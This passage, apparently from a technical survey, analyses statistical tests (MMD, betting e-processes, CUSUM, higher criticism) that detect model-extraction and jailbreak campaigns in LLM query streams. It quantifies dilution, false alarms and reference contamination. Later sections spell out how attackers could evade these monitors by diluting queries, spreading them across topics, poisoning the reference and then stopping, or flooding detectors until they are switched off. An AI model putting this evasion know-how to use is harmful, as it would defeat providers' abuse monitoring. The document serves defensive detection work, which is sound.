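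How much this matters depends on the window. At ten million queries a day, a window over all traffic fills in 13 seconds, less time than most people take to read an answer and reply. Few queries in the window would then come from the same conversation, although a program can send hundreds of similar requests in that time. In a single-account window, every query comes from the same source.

The provider can keep only one query per conversation, which removes most of the dependence but discards data. It can also shuffle whole conversations instead of individual queries. Or it can calibrate on past windows with the queries in their original order, so that the null distribution includes the usual amount of clustering.

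Liu and colleagues drew their calibration batches at random. This caused no problem with their datasets because they also drew the test windows at random. On real logs, random sampling would split up conversations and set the threshold too low for new windows, in which conversations are intact.

*Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel* (2022) covers sequences in which each observation depends on the one before. It bounds both the time between false alarms and the delay before detection, provided that the influence of earlier observations fades quickly enough. A long conversation may not meet that condition, since its last question can still depend on its first.

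### How many alarms are real

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when the provider runs thousands of tests. With 6,667 windows a day, a 5% rate means about 333 false alarms daily, and a 0.3% rate means about 20.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many windows contain an attack. Suppose ten windows a day contain one, and the test detects 93.7% of them, the average Liu and colleagues measured when a campaign supplied 10% of a window. The provider then gets about nine true alarms a day.

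| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 333 | 3% |
| 1% | 67 | 12% |
| 0.3% | 20 | 32% |
| 0.03% | 2 | 82% |

At the measured false-alarm rate of 0.3%, only about a third of the alarms are real. If one window a day contained an attack, fewer than one in twenty would be real. The last row overstates the test's performance, because a threshold strict enough for a 0.03% false-alarm rate would also miss more attacks.

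These calculations treat each alarm separately, but a large campaign should set off several close together. Suppose the provider responds only when three out of ten consecutive windows raise an alarm. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of 0.3%, they should trigger a response less than once a month, while a campaign that supplies 10% of every window would almost certainly trigger one. But the rule doesn't prevent false alarms from lasting, harmless changes, such as a new business customer or a public holiday, because these also affect many windows in a row.

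### Testing the same stream repeatedly

A fixed threshold limits the chance of a false alarm in any one test, but over many tests a false alarm becomes almost certain. At a rate of 0.3% per window, the first false alarm comes after 333 windows on average, or about 72 minutes of traffic.

The provider could make each test stricter, but to keep the chance of any false alarm in a day at 5%, it would have to test each window at a significance level of 0.00075%. A permutation test would need more than 133,000 shuffles per window to produce a p-value that small, and the 5% limit would cover only one day.

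The same problem arises when a provider keeps retesting one account as its queries accumulate, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares methods for monitoring language-model evaluations on streams of data in which nothing had changed. A standard test, repeated as data arrived, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A sequential method designed for repeated testing did so on about 3%. A conventional change detector with a calibrated threshold also controlled false alarms, but it missed a subtle real change.

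Tests of this kind are called *anytime-valid*. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) explains that they control the false-alarm rate across all sample sizes at once, so the analyst can check the results at any time. Many use *testing by betting*. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Each new batch of data multiplies the gambler's wealth by a *betting score*, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth over time is called an *e-process*. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α. With α = 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most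 5% however long the test runs.

In the earlier example, a campaign raises the share of step-by-step data-analysis queries from 10% to 14.5%. The provider pairs each new query with a random one from the reference, then multiplies the wealth by 1.2 if only the new query is of this type and by 0.8 if only the reference query is. Otherwise the wealth stays the same. Without a campaign, the two kinds of mismatch are equally common, so the expected multiplier is 1. With the campaign, the first kind occurs in about 13% of pairs and the second in under 9%, and the wealth takes about 640 queries on average to reach 20.

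In practice, the provider does not know which type of query to bet on, so the test has to learn this from the data, which takes longer. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses MMD to do this. Richter and colleagues instead trained a neural network on the earlier batches and used it to bet on the next. They tested whether a language model's answers had become more toxic, so their results are for outputs, not incoming queries. False alarms stayed below 4% with α set at 5%. The test often detected a changed model within a few hundred answers, and it detected the least-changed models almost 80% of the time within 2,000.

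They also added a tolerance, ε, so that the test rejects only if the difference between the distributions exceeds ε. A test on query traffic needs a similar tolerance, or it will eventually reject because of harmless day-to-day differences. A provider could set ε from the usual difference between two ordinary days. But the proof assumes that each batch is independent of the earlier ones, and conversations that span batches would violate that assumption.

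Betting tests also lose wealth during benign traffic, which is another drawback for continuous monitoring. In the example, 1,000 benign queries typically reduce the wealth from 1 to about 0.025, and a campaign that starts then takes more than twice as long to raise it to 20 as it would have from 1. After a day of benign traffic, the test would be practically useless.

*Change-point methods* avoid this by looking for a recent change. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) method, for instance, resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A method that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so researchers judge it by two averages. According to *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm* (2024), the *average run length* is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the *expected detection delay* is the expected time to an alarm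 after a change.

Raising the threshold lengthens both the time between false alarms and the time needed to detect a campaign. If a provider that receives ten million queries a day resets the wealth in this way and raises the threshold from 20 to ten million, false alarms will be at least ten million queries apart on average, so there will be no more than about one a day. Detecting the campaign will then take about 3,400 queries instead of 640, but that is still only about 30 seconds of traffic. A single account that sends a few hundred queries a week would take months to send that many.

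The scan B-statistic applies the same idea to MMD. It averages the MMD between the latest window and several reference blocks, much as Liu and colleagues do, but sets the threshold for a given average run length. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) combines MMD with CUSUM and proves a lower bound on the time to a false alarm and an upper bound on the detection delay. *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (2025) approximates the kernel with a fixed set of random features, which avoids comparing every pair of queries. On simulated 20-dimensional data, its method detected every change sooner than the competing kernel methods. Query embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so this advantage may not carry over to them.

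These methods also need a rule for how much past data to use. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) notes that a long history makes the estimates steadier but can delay detection, and it proposes a method that adjusts the length to the data. With a long history, even very diluted campaigns become detectable in principle. If the campaign in the example made up 1% of traffic, a CUSUM with smaller bets and the threshold of ten million would detect it after about 74,000 queries, or 11 minutes. But the alarm would reflect a rise in data-analysis queries from 10% to 10.9%, which ordinary users could easily cause.

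## How small a batch, and how diluted a campaign, can a test catch?

A test can miss a campaign because the window is too small or because benign queries make up too much of it. If the attacker fraction ρ falls by half, the provider needs a window about four times as large to detect the same campaign.

### The dilution law

Let *P* be the distribution of benign queries and *A* the distribution of attack queries. A query picked at random from the window comes from *A* with probability ρ and from *P* otherwise, so the window's distribution is the mixture *Q* = (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*A*. Because a mean embedding is an average, the mean embedding of a mixture is the same mixture of the two mean embeddings:

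μ_*Q* = (1 − ρ)μ_*P* + ρμ_*A*

Subtracting μ_*P* from both sides gives μ_*Q* − μ_*P* = ρ(μ_*A* − μ_*P*). The window is therefore ρ times as far from the benign distribution as pure attack traffic would be, and squaring that distance gives

MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = ρ² MMD²(*P*, *A*)

At ρ = 5%, squared MMD is 1/400 of its undiluted value.

The noise in the estimate does not shrink with ρ. With *n* queries in the window and *n* in the reference batch, its standard deviation under the null hypothesis is about *c*/*n*, where *c* depends on the kernel and the benign traffic. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore *n*ρ² MMD²(*P*, *A*)/*c*, and keeping it constant as ρ falls requires *n* to grow as 1/ρ². Detecting a campaign that makes up 5% of the window takes a window 400 times as large as detecting a pure attack, and at 1% the window must be 10,000 times as large. The number of attack queries in the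 window, *n*ρ, grows only as 1/ρ, so at 5% the attacker sends 20 times as many queries as in a pure attack before the test detects the campaign.

The earlier counting example follows the same law. If a share *q* of ordinary queries is of the type the campaign sends, the excess count is ρ√(*n*(1 − *q*)/*q*) standard deviations. With *q* = 10%, ρ = 5% and *n* = 1,000, the excess is 4.7 standard deviations. At ρ = 1%, the provider needs 25,000 queries to reach 4.7 again.

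The size of the reference also matters. Zhou and colleagues informally derive the same quadratic law for their own statistics, using an effective sample size of *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *m* is the number of reference queries. If the reference stays at 100 while the window grows from 50 to 1,000, the effective size rises only from 33 to 91. A provider with millions of stored queries can avoid this limit, but even an unlimited reference gives only twice the effective size of a reference as large as the window.

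The law assumes that queries are independent, that the attack queries have the same distribution however diluted they are, and that the kernel is fixed and can distinguish *A* from *P*. If MMD(*P*, *A*) is zero, no window is large enough to detect the campaign.

The most doubtful assumption is that the benign queries in the window come from exactly the same distribution as the reference. If 1% of benign queries change subject, the mean embedding can move as far as it would under a 1% campaign, and a larger window does not reduce this movement.

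### Detection rates for extraction queries

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of dilution on fourteen pairs of datasets, each with one set of extraction queries and one set of benign queries. The extraction queries came from four published methods:

- Query-Efficient-Med (one pair) generates medical questions to copy a model's medical knowledge. The benign queries are medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.
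- Model Leeching (one pair) wraps questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, in an extraction template. The benign queries are the original questions.
- MeaeQ (four pairs) selects useful text from a Wikipedia collection. The benign queries are film reviews, news articles or social-media posts.
- BERT-API extraction (eight pairs) sends either random words or natural Wikipedia text. The benign queries come from four standard language datasets.

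Each of three runs tested 50 windows of 1,500 queries for every pair and attacker fraction. Six earlier detectors were adapted to the same windows, and every threshold was set from benign queries alone.

| Method | False alarms | Detected at 5% | At 10% | At 25% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
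| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance, DATE and pseudo-class energy score how unusual each query is, then average the scores over the window. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the centre of benign traffic, allowing for the directions in which benign queries vary most. DATE uses a neural network trained to detect replaced words, and pseudo-class energy uses distances to clusters of benign queries. The other three methods score the queries as a group. SEAT counts unusually similar pairs, PRADA uses the distances between nearest neighbours, and CAP measures how much of the embedding space the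 queries cover.

Only Mahalanobis distance beat MMD at the 5% fraction, but at 6,667 windows a day it would produce about 950 false alarms, compared with 20 for MMD. A provider that could tolerate more false alarms could instead lower the MMD threshold. On five of the pairs, lowering it to the 90th percentile raised detection at the 5% fraction from 74.4% to 83.6% and raised the false-alarm rate to 1.6%.

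The averages understate how well Mahalanobis distance performed on some pairs, because its false alarms were concentrated in a few. On the medical pair, the reported mean and spread imply that it flagged every benign window in one run and none in the other two. With news articles as the benign queries, it detected 98.7% of windows at the 5% fraction with 0.7% false alarms, while MMD detected 28.0%. A provider could run the test on its own held-out traffic to see whether false alarms are frequent there.

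### Which extraction campaigns are hard to detect

MMD's results also varied widely around the 59.0% average. At the 5% fraction, the test detected every window containing Model Leeching's templates but only 4.0% of windows in the two hardest pairs. The eight BERT-API pairs may help explain this difference because they use two kinds of attack text with the same benign datasets.

| Benign queries | Random words at 5% | Wikipedia text at 5% | Wikipedia text at 10% |
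|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 88.0% | 52.7% | 100% |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 65.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 86.0% | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 90.7% | 4.0% | 51.3% |

At the 5% fraction, the test detected an average of 82.5% of the windows with random words, but only 18.0% of those with Wikipedia text. It did worst on SQuAD and BoolQ, which are based on Wikipedia articles. These two pairs also account for nearly all the missed windows at the 10% fraction, where detection was at least 99% for the other twelve pairs.

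Of the campaigns that companies disclosed in 2026, Alibaba's should be among the easier to detect, because its fixed instruction resembles Model Leeching's template. Moonshot's relayed customer questions are closer to the Wikipedia text, because they resemble what the provider's other users send.

Only the medical pair uses benign queries that people had sent to a chatbot. On that pair, MMD detected 46.7% of windows at the 5% fraction and all of them at 10%. The 46.7% figure is unreliable because the standard deviation between runs was 37 points. Twelve of the pairs imitate attacks on models built for a single task, such as rating film reviews, and their benign queries are much less varied than the coding, translation and advice queries that a commercial service receives. The 59.0% average is therefore a poor guide to the detection rate a provider would get at the same fraction.

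The choice of embedding model changed the results less than the choice of dataset. Across the five models, average detection ranged from 52.0% to 72.1% at the 5% fraction and from 91.4% to 100% at the 10% fraction. The model used for the main results came fourth at 5% and last at 10%, so a provider might improve on those results by choosing another model. At 5%, e5-base-v2 had the highest detection rate, with 0.6% false alarms.

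### How large the window has to be

Liu and colleagues varied the window size on five of the pairs. Reducing the window from 1,500 queries to 100 lowered detection from 74.4% to 1.2% when 5% of the queries were attack queries, and from 93.6% to 4.8% when 10% were. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 1.2% across the window sizes. At 5%, a window of 100 contains five attack queries, and the test was hardly more likely to flag it than a benign window.

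By the dilution law, detection for a given campaign should depend on *n*ρ², so the four results can be put in order.

| Window size | Attacker fraction | *n*ρ² | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 15 | 93.6% |

The order matches the law's prediction, although four points are a weak check. For a window of 100 at the 25% fraction, *n*ρ² is 6.25, so detection should lie between 74.4% and 93.6%. Liu and colleagues write that detection stayed "close to or at 100.0%" for fractions of 25% and above at every window size. However, in their chart's caption they claim this only for 50% and 100%, and they give no separate figure for small windows at 25%.

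The law also gives rough estimates for untested fractions. The next table shows the window needed to keep *n*ρ² at 15 and the time needed to fill it, again assuming the provider receives ten million queries a day. Only the 10% row is based on a measurement.

| Attacker fraction | Window needed | Attack queries in it | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 240 | 60 | 2 seconds |
| 10% | 1,500 | 150 | 13 seconds |
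| 5% | 6,000 | 300 | 52 seconds |
| 1% | 150,000 | 1,500 | 22 minutes |
| 0.1% | 15 million | 15,000 | 36 hours |

On a large service, a test can detect a campaign that makes up 1% of queries if benign traffic stays stable for 22 minutes. The July spike on OpenAI's models would be harder to detect. It would make up only 0.08% of the assumed traffic, so the test would need a window of about 23 million queries, which takes 2.3 days to fill, and the spike lasted two days. The spike would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary users' day-to-day changes in behavior, which are larger.

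Testing accounts separately avoids most of the dilution. For an account with 670 queries, the average in Anthropic's February disclosure, *n*ρ² reaches 15 if 15% of them are extraction queries, so the account could mix in many unrelated requests and still be detected. With 56 queries, as in Moonshot's relayed accounts, about half would have to be extraction queries. With four, as in the July spike, testing accounts one at a time would not work. These estimates assume that the provider has calibrated a threshold for single accounts.

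### Evidence on jailbreaks

The direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from the workshop paper *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, which applies its test to hidden states. The abstract lists heavy dilution among the main difficulties but gives no window sizes, attacker fractions or detection rates, so the test's reported advantage over standard two-sample tests cannot be compared with the figures for extraction.

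The abstract does give a reason to use a test that adapts to the data. The test separated two groups of jailbreaks, elaborate scenarios and direct requests, that lie in nearly perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states. A test that monitored only one of these directions could miss the other group entirely. A provider could monitor a single direction if, as one account holds, a language model's refusals depended on that direction alone. The same two groups also appear in benign prompts, so a change in their proportions need not indicate an attack.

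### What small batches of images show

Zhou and colleagues studied much smaller windows, but with images. They attacked a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by changing each pixel very slightly. They ran the tests on the classifier's internal features at a 5% significance level. When every image in the window was an attack, a single-kernel MMD test detected 83% of windows with 50 images, 49% with 20 and 29% with 10. MMD-DUAL, which learns and combines several kernels, detected 75% with 10 images. The variance discrepancy, which compares only the spread of the two samples, detected every window at every size, although attacks designed to evade it were much more successful.

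They also replaced some of the 50 attack images with clean ones. Their full method, USAD, combines the variance discrepancy with a second statistic. They compute that statistic by adding random noise to each image many times and comparing how much the classifier's features vary.

| Attack images in a window of 50 | Single-kernel MMD | MMD-DUAL | Variance discrepancy | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
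| 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 62% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 34% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 20% | 27% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
| 0% (false alarms) | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

The single-kernel results roughly follow the dilution law. A 50-image window with 80% attack images has the same *n*ρ² as a pure window of 32 attack images. The test detected 62% of those diluted windows and 65% of pure windows with 30 images. The match is worse at 60% attack images, which corresponds to a pure window of 18. The test detected 34% of those diluted windows, compared with 49% of pure windows with 20 images.

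Zhou and colleagues also tested MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, the two methods described earlier for combining kernels. For 50 undiluted attack images, one table gives detection rates of 91.2% for MMDAgg and 100% for MMD-FUSE, while another gives 100% and 90.8%. The labels were probably swapped in one of the tables, so these results cannot show which method is better.

In another experiment with a stronger attack, the windows held up to 1,000 images while the reference stayed at 100. At a 10% attacker fraction, USAD's detection rate rose from 65% with 50 images to 96% with 1,000. At 5%, it rose from 15% to 40%, and at 1% it never exceeded 9%. Single-kernel MMD's detection rate stayed close to its false-alarm rate even at 10%. The small reference probably explains part of this, since Liu and colleagues compared each window of 1,500 with reference batches of the same size.

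These results may well not carry over to language models. An attacker makes an adversarial image by pushing a normal image across the classifier's decision boundary, and the tests examine features from that same classifier, so the attack leaves a similar trace across images. Jailbreak prompts aren't slightly altered benign prompts. An attacker can write a long story, switch languages or ask directly, and each of these may affect the model's hidden states differently. Extraction queries may leave no such trace, because many are ordinary requests that the model answers as intended.

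The variance discrepancy is also weak against diluted campaigns. Suppose the average similarity is 0.90 between two campaign queries and 0.40 between any other pair. A window containing only campaign queries then has an average similarity of 0.90, so its spread is clearly smaller than the reference's. If campaign queries make up 5% of the window, only one pair in 400 consists of two campaign queries. The average similarity rises from 0.40 to 0.40125, so the spread barely changes.

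Squared MMD also falls to 0.00125 in this example, but it is less noisy than the variance discrepancy. Some benign queries are more typical than others, so the average similarity within a window depends on which ones arrive. The cross-sample term in MMD cancels most of this variation, while the variance discrepancy leaves it in. Comparing spread might therefore help detect a single account that repeatedly sends one template, but probably not the same template hidden in overall traffic.

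### What may help when attacks are rare

MMD compares all the queries at once, so it mostly measures benign traffic. If the attack queries are concentrated in one region, the provider can search for that region instead.

One approach is to score every query by how unusual it is and examine only the highest scores. Suppose a window of 1,500 queries contains 15 attack queries (1%), and all of them score as high as the top 0.1% of the reference. A benign window would have 1.5 queries in that range on average. This window would have about 16.5, an excess of 12 standard deviations. If the attack queries only reach the top 10%, the expected count in that range rises from 150 to about 163.5, an excess of only 1.2 standard deviations.

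The provider does not know in advance which cut-off to use. *Higher criticism* is a statistic that covers all of them. It is the largest value, over all cut-offs, of the difference between the observed and expected share of queries above the cut-off, divided by the standard deviation. Taking the largest of many values also raises the result for benign windows, so the provider has to set the threshold by running the same search on benign traffic. The provider also needs a large reference, because the top 0.1% of a 1,000-query reference is a single query.

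*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) reduces each observation to an outlier score and compares the two samples at a range of weighted thresholds. Its null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference, rather than exactly equal to it. This serves the same purpose as the tolerance ε in the betting test.

Looking for extreme scores probably works better for detecting jailbreak campaigns than extraction campaigns. A jailbreak attempt often looks suspicious by itself, and the provider already has classifiers that score it. A cluster of scores just below the blocking threshold could reveal a campaign even if every prompt got through. An extraction query may look ordinary, in which case its score won't be extreme.

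The provider could also divide the traffic into subgroups, such as topics or types of customer, and test each one. If the July spike fell entirely within a topic that receives 1% of queries, the attacker fraction within that topic would be 8% instead of 0.08%. To keep *n*ρ² at 15, the provider would need about 2,300 queries on the topic, which would arrive in 34 minutes, compared with 2.3 days for a test on overall traffic.

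The gain in practice would be smaller. A campaign on tax law differs less from other tax questions than from general traffic, so MMD(*P*, *A*) is smaller within the topic. Testing 100 topics also requires a stricter threshold for each test. An attacker who spreads queries evenly over many topics removes most of the benefit.

The subgroups don't have to be fixed in advance. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) introduces SparKer, which fits a small number of Gaussian kernels to the regions where the new sample and the reference differ most. It estimates the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more common a kind of observation is in the new sample than in the reference. The paper reports that SparKer, using a handful of kernels, found significant anomalies in data with thousands of dimensions, including intrusion-detection data. Query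 embeddings have fewer dimensions than that, but the abstract mentions no tests on language-model queries.

The provider can also pool evidence over several windows, and the pooling method makes a large difference. The earlier rule responds when three out of ten windows raise an alarm. If windows are independent and the test detects 52.7% of them, as it did with Wikipedia text among film reviews at the 5% fraction, the rule detects the campaign about 96% of the time. At the 4.0% detection rate for BoolQ, it does so less than 1% of the time, because it reduces each window's score to a yes or no before combining the evidence.

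Averaging the scores themselves keeps more information, but the noise falls only with the square root of the number of windows. If the attacker fraction drops from 5% to 1%, the signal becomes 25 times weaker, and the provider has to average 625 times as many windows to compensate. Merging the queries into one large window requires only 25 times as many queries. Comparing every pair in such a window would be slow, but the random-feature approximation described earlier needs only a running average for each sample.

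For the BoolQ campaign, merging ten windows of 1,500 gives one window of 15,000. By the dilution law, a 5% fraction in the merged window is as detectable as a fraction of about 16% in a single original window. Liu and colleagues detected this campaign 51.3% of the time at 10% and every time at 25%, so the merged test would probably detect a 5% fraction more often than not.

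## What happens when attack queries get into the reference?

The detection rates above assume that the reference contains only benign queries. If a campaign was already running when the provider collected the reference, the test may miss that campaign and may also flag windows that contain no attack.

### Why the gap between the two shares matters

Let the contamination, *c*, be the share of the reference that came from attackers. Suppose the attack queries in the reference and those in the window come from the same distribution *A*. Both samples are then mixtures of *A* and the benign distribution *P*:

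Reference: *R* = (1 − *c*)*P* + *cA*

Window: *Q* = (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*A*

Subtracting one mean embedding from the other gives

μ_*Q* − μ_*R* = (ρ − *c*)(μ_*A* − μ_*P*)

and squaring the length of this difference gives

MMD²(*R*, *Q*) = (ρ − *c*)² MMD²(*P*, *A*)

With a clean reference, *c* is zero and this is the dilution law. Otherwise the test responds to the gap between the two shares, whichever is larger. If attackers supplied 5% of the reference, a window with 5% attack queries has the same distribution as the reference, so no two-sample test can detect the campaign, however large the window. A benign window and a window with 10% attack queries are both as far from this reference as a window with 5% attack queries would be from a clean one.

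If attack queries make up a smaller share of the reference (*c*) than of the window, the test is weaker but can still detect the campaign. To detect a 5% campaign as reliably as with a clean reference, the provider needs a window about 1.6 times as large if *c* is 1%, four times as large if it is 2.5%, and 25 times as large if it is 4%.

Detecting smaller campaigns requires larger windows, which also make the test more sensitive to contamination, so the reference has to be cleaner. False alarms on benign windows depend on *nc*², just as detection depends on *n*ρ² when the reference is clean. With 1,500 queries and 1% contamination, *nc*² is 0.15, which is too small to matter. But a provider needs about 150,000 queries to detect 1% campaigns, and the same contamination then gives an *nc*² of 15. In the window-size experiments, the test flagged 93.6% of windows at that level.

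A similar square law applies when analysts fit a model to data by minimising MMD. *Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (2025) bounds the squared MMD error by a multiple of the squared share of outliers, as long as missing data are not the main source of error.

Squaring the gap discards its sign, but the provider can recover it from the peaks and troughs of the witness function. A new campaign adds a cluster of queries to the window, whereas a benign window tested against a contaminated reference lacks a cluster that the reference contains. An analyst who checks the sign after an alarm could therefore find that the reference is contaminated.

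The formula changes if the reference contains a different campaign from the one in the window. If the two campaigns shift the mean embedding in perpendicular directions, the squared MMD is ρ² times the undiluted value for the new campaign plus *c*² times that for the old one. The old campaign then doesn't hide the new one, but it still raises the scores of benign windows. This could happen with jailbreaks, since elaborate scenarios and direct requests lie in nearly perpendicular directions in a model's hidden states.

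### What happened with extraction queries

Liu and colleagues added extraction queries to the reference pool, recalculated the threshold from the contaminated pool, and tested windows of 1,500 queries.

| Contamination of the reference | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
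| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When attack queries made up 5% of the reference, the test flagged most of the benign windows and almost none of the windows with 5% attack queries. When they made up 10%, it flagged nearly every benign window and missed every window with 10% attack queries. The test always flagged windows made up entirely of attack queries, because their share of attack queries was still at least 90 percentage points higher than the reference's.

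The results look more orderly when sorted by the gap between ρ and *c*.

| Gap in percentage points | Share of windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1%, 0.3%, 0.0% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 31.0% |
| 5 | 59.7%, 62.7%, 57.4%, 62.6% |
| 9 | 88.6% |
| 10 | 90.0%, 93.9% |

Four settings have a gap of five points, and their alarm rates all lie between 57% and 63%. Two of them had attack queries in only one sample, either the window or the reference, and the other two had them in both. Liu and colleagues did not group their results by gap, so this reading is an inference from their table. The table averages over fourteen pairs of datasets but uses a single random seed. Each rate comes from about 700 windows, so chance alone could move it by about two points, and the four rates agree roughly as closely as one could expect.

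The false alarms would overwhelm a provider. At 6,667 windows a day, a rate of 62.7% means about 4,200 false alarms daily.

However, the provider might not notice the problem when it sets up the test, because it would normally measure false alarms on queries held back from the same logs, which would also contain the campaign. The gap between those queries and the reference would be zero, and the measured false alarm rate would look excellent. The false alarms showed up in the experiment because its held-back queries were clean.

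Suppose a provider had collected its reference from live traffic in June, during the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. If the campaign had kept the same share of traffic in July, the test would not have raised an alarm. Once the campaign ended, windows of ordinary traffic would have set off false alarms.

### How attack queries get in

The most obvious way for attack queries to get into the reference is through a campaign that nobody has noticed yet. According to the US agencies, extraction campaigns had been running for over a year before Anthropic's first disclosure, so a reference collected in that time could contain some of their queries. A provider may also build a detector only after an incident and start collecting the reference while the attack is still under way.

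Removing the queries of banned accounts from the reference helps, but queries from accounts that the provider wrongly considers innocent remain. Proxy networks make such mistakes more likely by mixing extraction queries with other customers' requests. Filtering the reference with single-query classifiers has a similar weakness, because it leaves in the attacks that those classifiers miss, which are the ones the provider wants a two-sample test to catch.

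Attackers can also contaminate the data on purpose. Security researchers call this *poisoning* and studied it in network monitoring long before language models became a target. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) examined a detector that learned the main patterns in one week's internet backbone traffic and looked for deviations the next week. An attacker who added meaningless traffic during the learning week could make a later attack look normal. Adding about 10% to the traffic on the affected links raised the share of missed attacks from 4% to 24%. A follow-up, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), evaluated three poisoning schemes and presented a defence.

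Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a method closer to MMD. The method averages all past data points to find a centre and flags any new point farther than a distance *r* from that centre. With a kernel, the centre is the mean embedding of the past data. The attacker can only add points, and the detector discards any it flags. The attacker's best strategy is therefore to send points at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. Each accepted point moves the centre slightly towards the attack, until the attack falls within the region.

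The number of poisoned points needed to move the detector's centre depends on how much past data the detector keeps. If it keeps all of it, each new point counts for less than the one before, so the number needed grows exponentially with the distance. If it keeps a fixed number of points, the number needed grows linearly. Starting from *n* points, moving the centre by 3*r* takes about 19*n* poisoned points with unlimited memory, but about 3*n* if each new point replaces an average old one. However, a detector with unlimited memory adapts very slowly to real changes in what users do.

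Kloft and Laskov also found that if the attacker controls at most a fixed share of the traffic, the centre can move only a strictly limited distance. A provider could aim for something similar by taking at most one query per account for the reference. Z.AI's 273 accounts would then have contributed at most 273 queries, instead of a share of 3.4 million. The July spike on OpenAI's models had about four queries per account, so it would have shrunk far less. The provider would also have to sample its windows in the same way, because heavy users' queries would otherwise be more common in the windows than in the reference and cause false alarms.

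Poisoning a two-sample test takes less skill than dragging a centre. According to the gap formula, the attacker only has to run the campaign while the provider is collecting the reference, then keep the campaign's share of traffic about the same. An attacker who wants to disable the test can instead contaminate the reference and then stop the campaign. Kloft and Laskov mention a cruder version, in which attackers send so much nonsense that the false alarms force the operator to switch the detector off.

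### Cleaning the reference

Liu and colleagues recommend starting from trusted seed data, though they did not test this. A provider could use queries from its own staff, from business customers whose identity it has verified, or from a period before the model was worth copying. Queries from any of these sources will differ somewhat from the public's. If 5% of ordinary queries are of a kind missing from the seed data, a benign window differs from the seed data as much as a window with 5% attack queries of that kind would differ from a clean reference.

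Trusted data is also scarce. With 500 trusted queries and a window of 1,500, the effective sample size is 375, compared with 750 for a reference as large as the window. This halves the signal-to-noise ratio even if the 500 queries are representative.

**Correcting with an audit.** A provider can keep its large, contaminated reference and correct for the contamination with a small set of trusted labels. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) describes a method that needs a rough score for every query, such as a classifier's estimate of how likely it is to be benign, and exact labels for a random subset.

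Suppose we estimate from the scores that 98% of 10,000 reference queries are benign. Reviewers check 500 at random and find that the scores are three percentage points too high on average, so we correct the estimate to 95%. The method weights each query by how likely it is to be benign and applies the same kind of correction to the kernel sums that make up MMD. The corrected sums are right on average no matter how poor the scores are. In an experiment where the two clean distributions were identical, the corrected estimate stayed close to the estimate perfect labels would have given, even as contamination rose.

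Halving the remaining error takes four times as many labels. In the example, if the scores carry no information about individual queries, 500 labels estimate the benign share with a standard error of about one percentage point. In the experiment on extraction queries, one point of contamination halved detection of 5% campaigns. The labels also have to be correct, and labeling extraction queries correctly would require investigating the accounts behind them.

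The provider could instead trim the reference by deleting its most suspicious queries. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) studied this in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, for detectors that judge one item at a time. Their detector gives each item an outlier score, and the item's p-value is roughly the share of the reference that scores at least as high.

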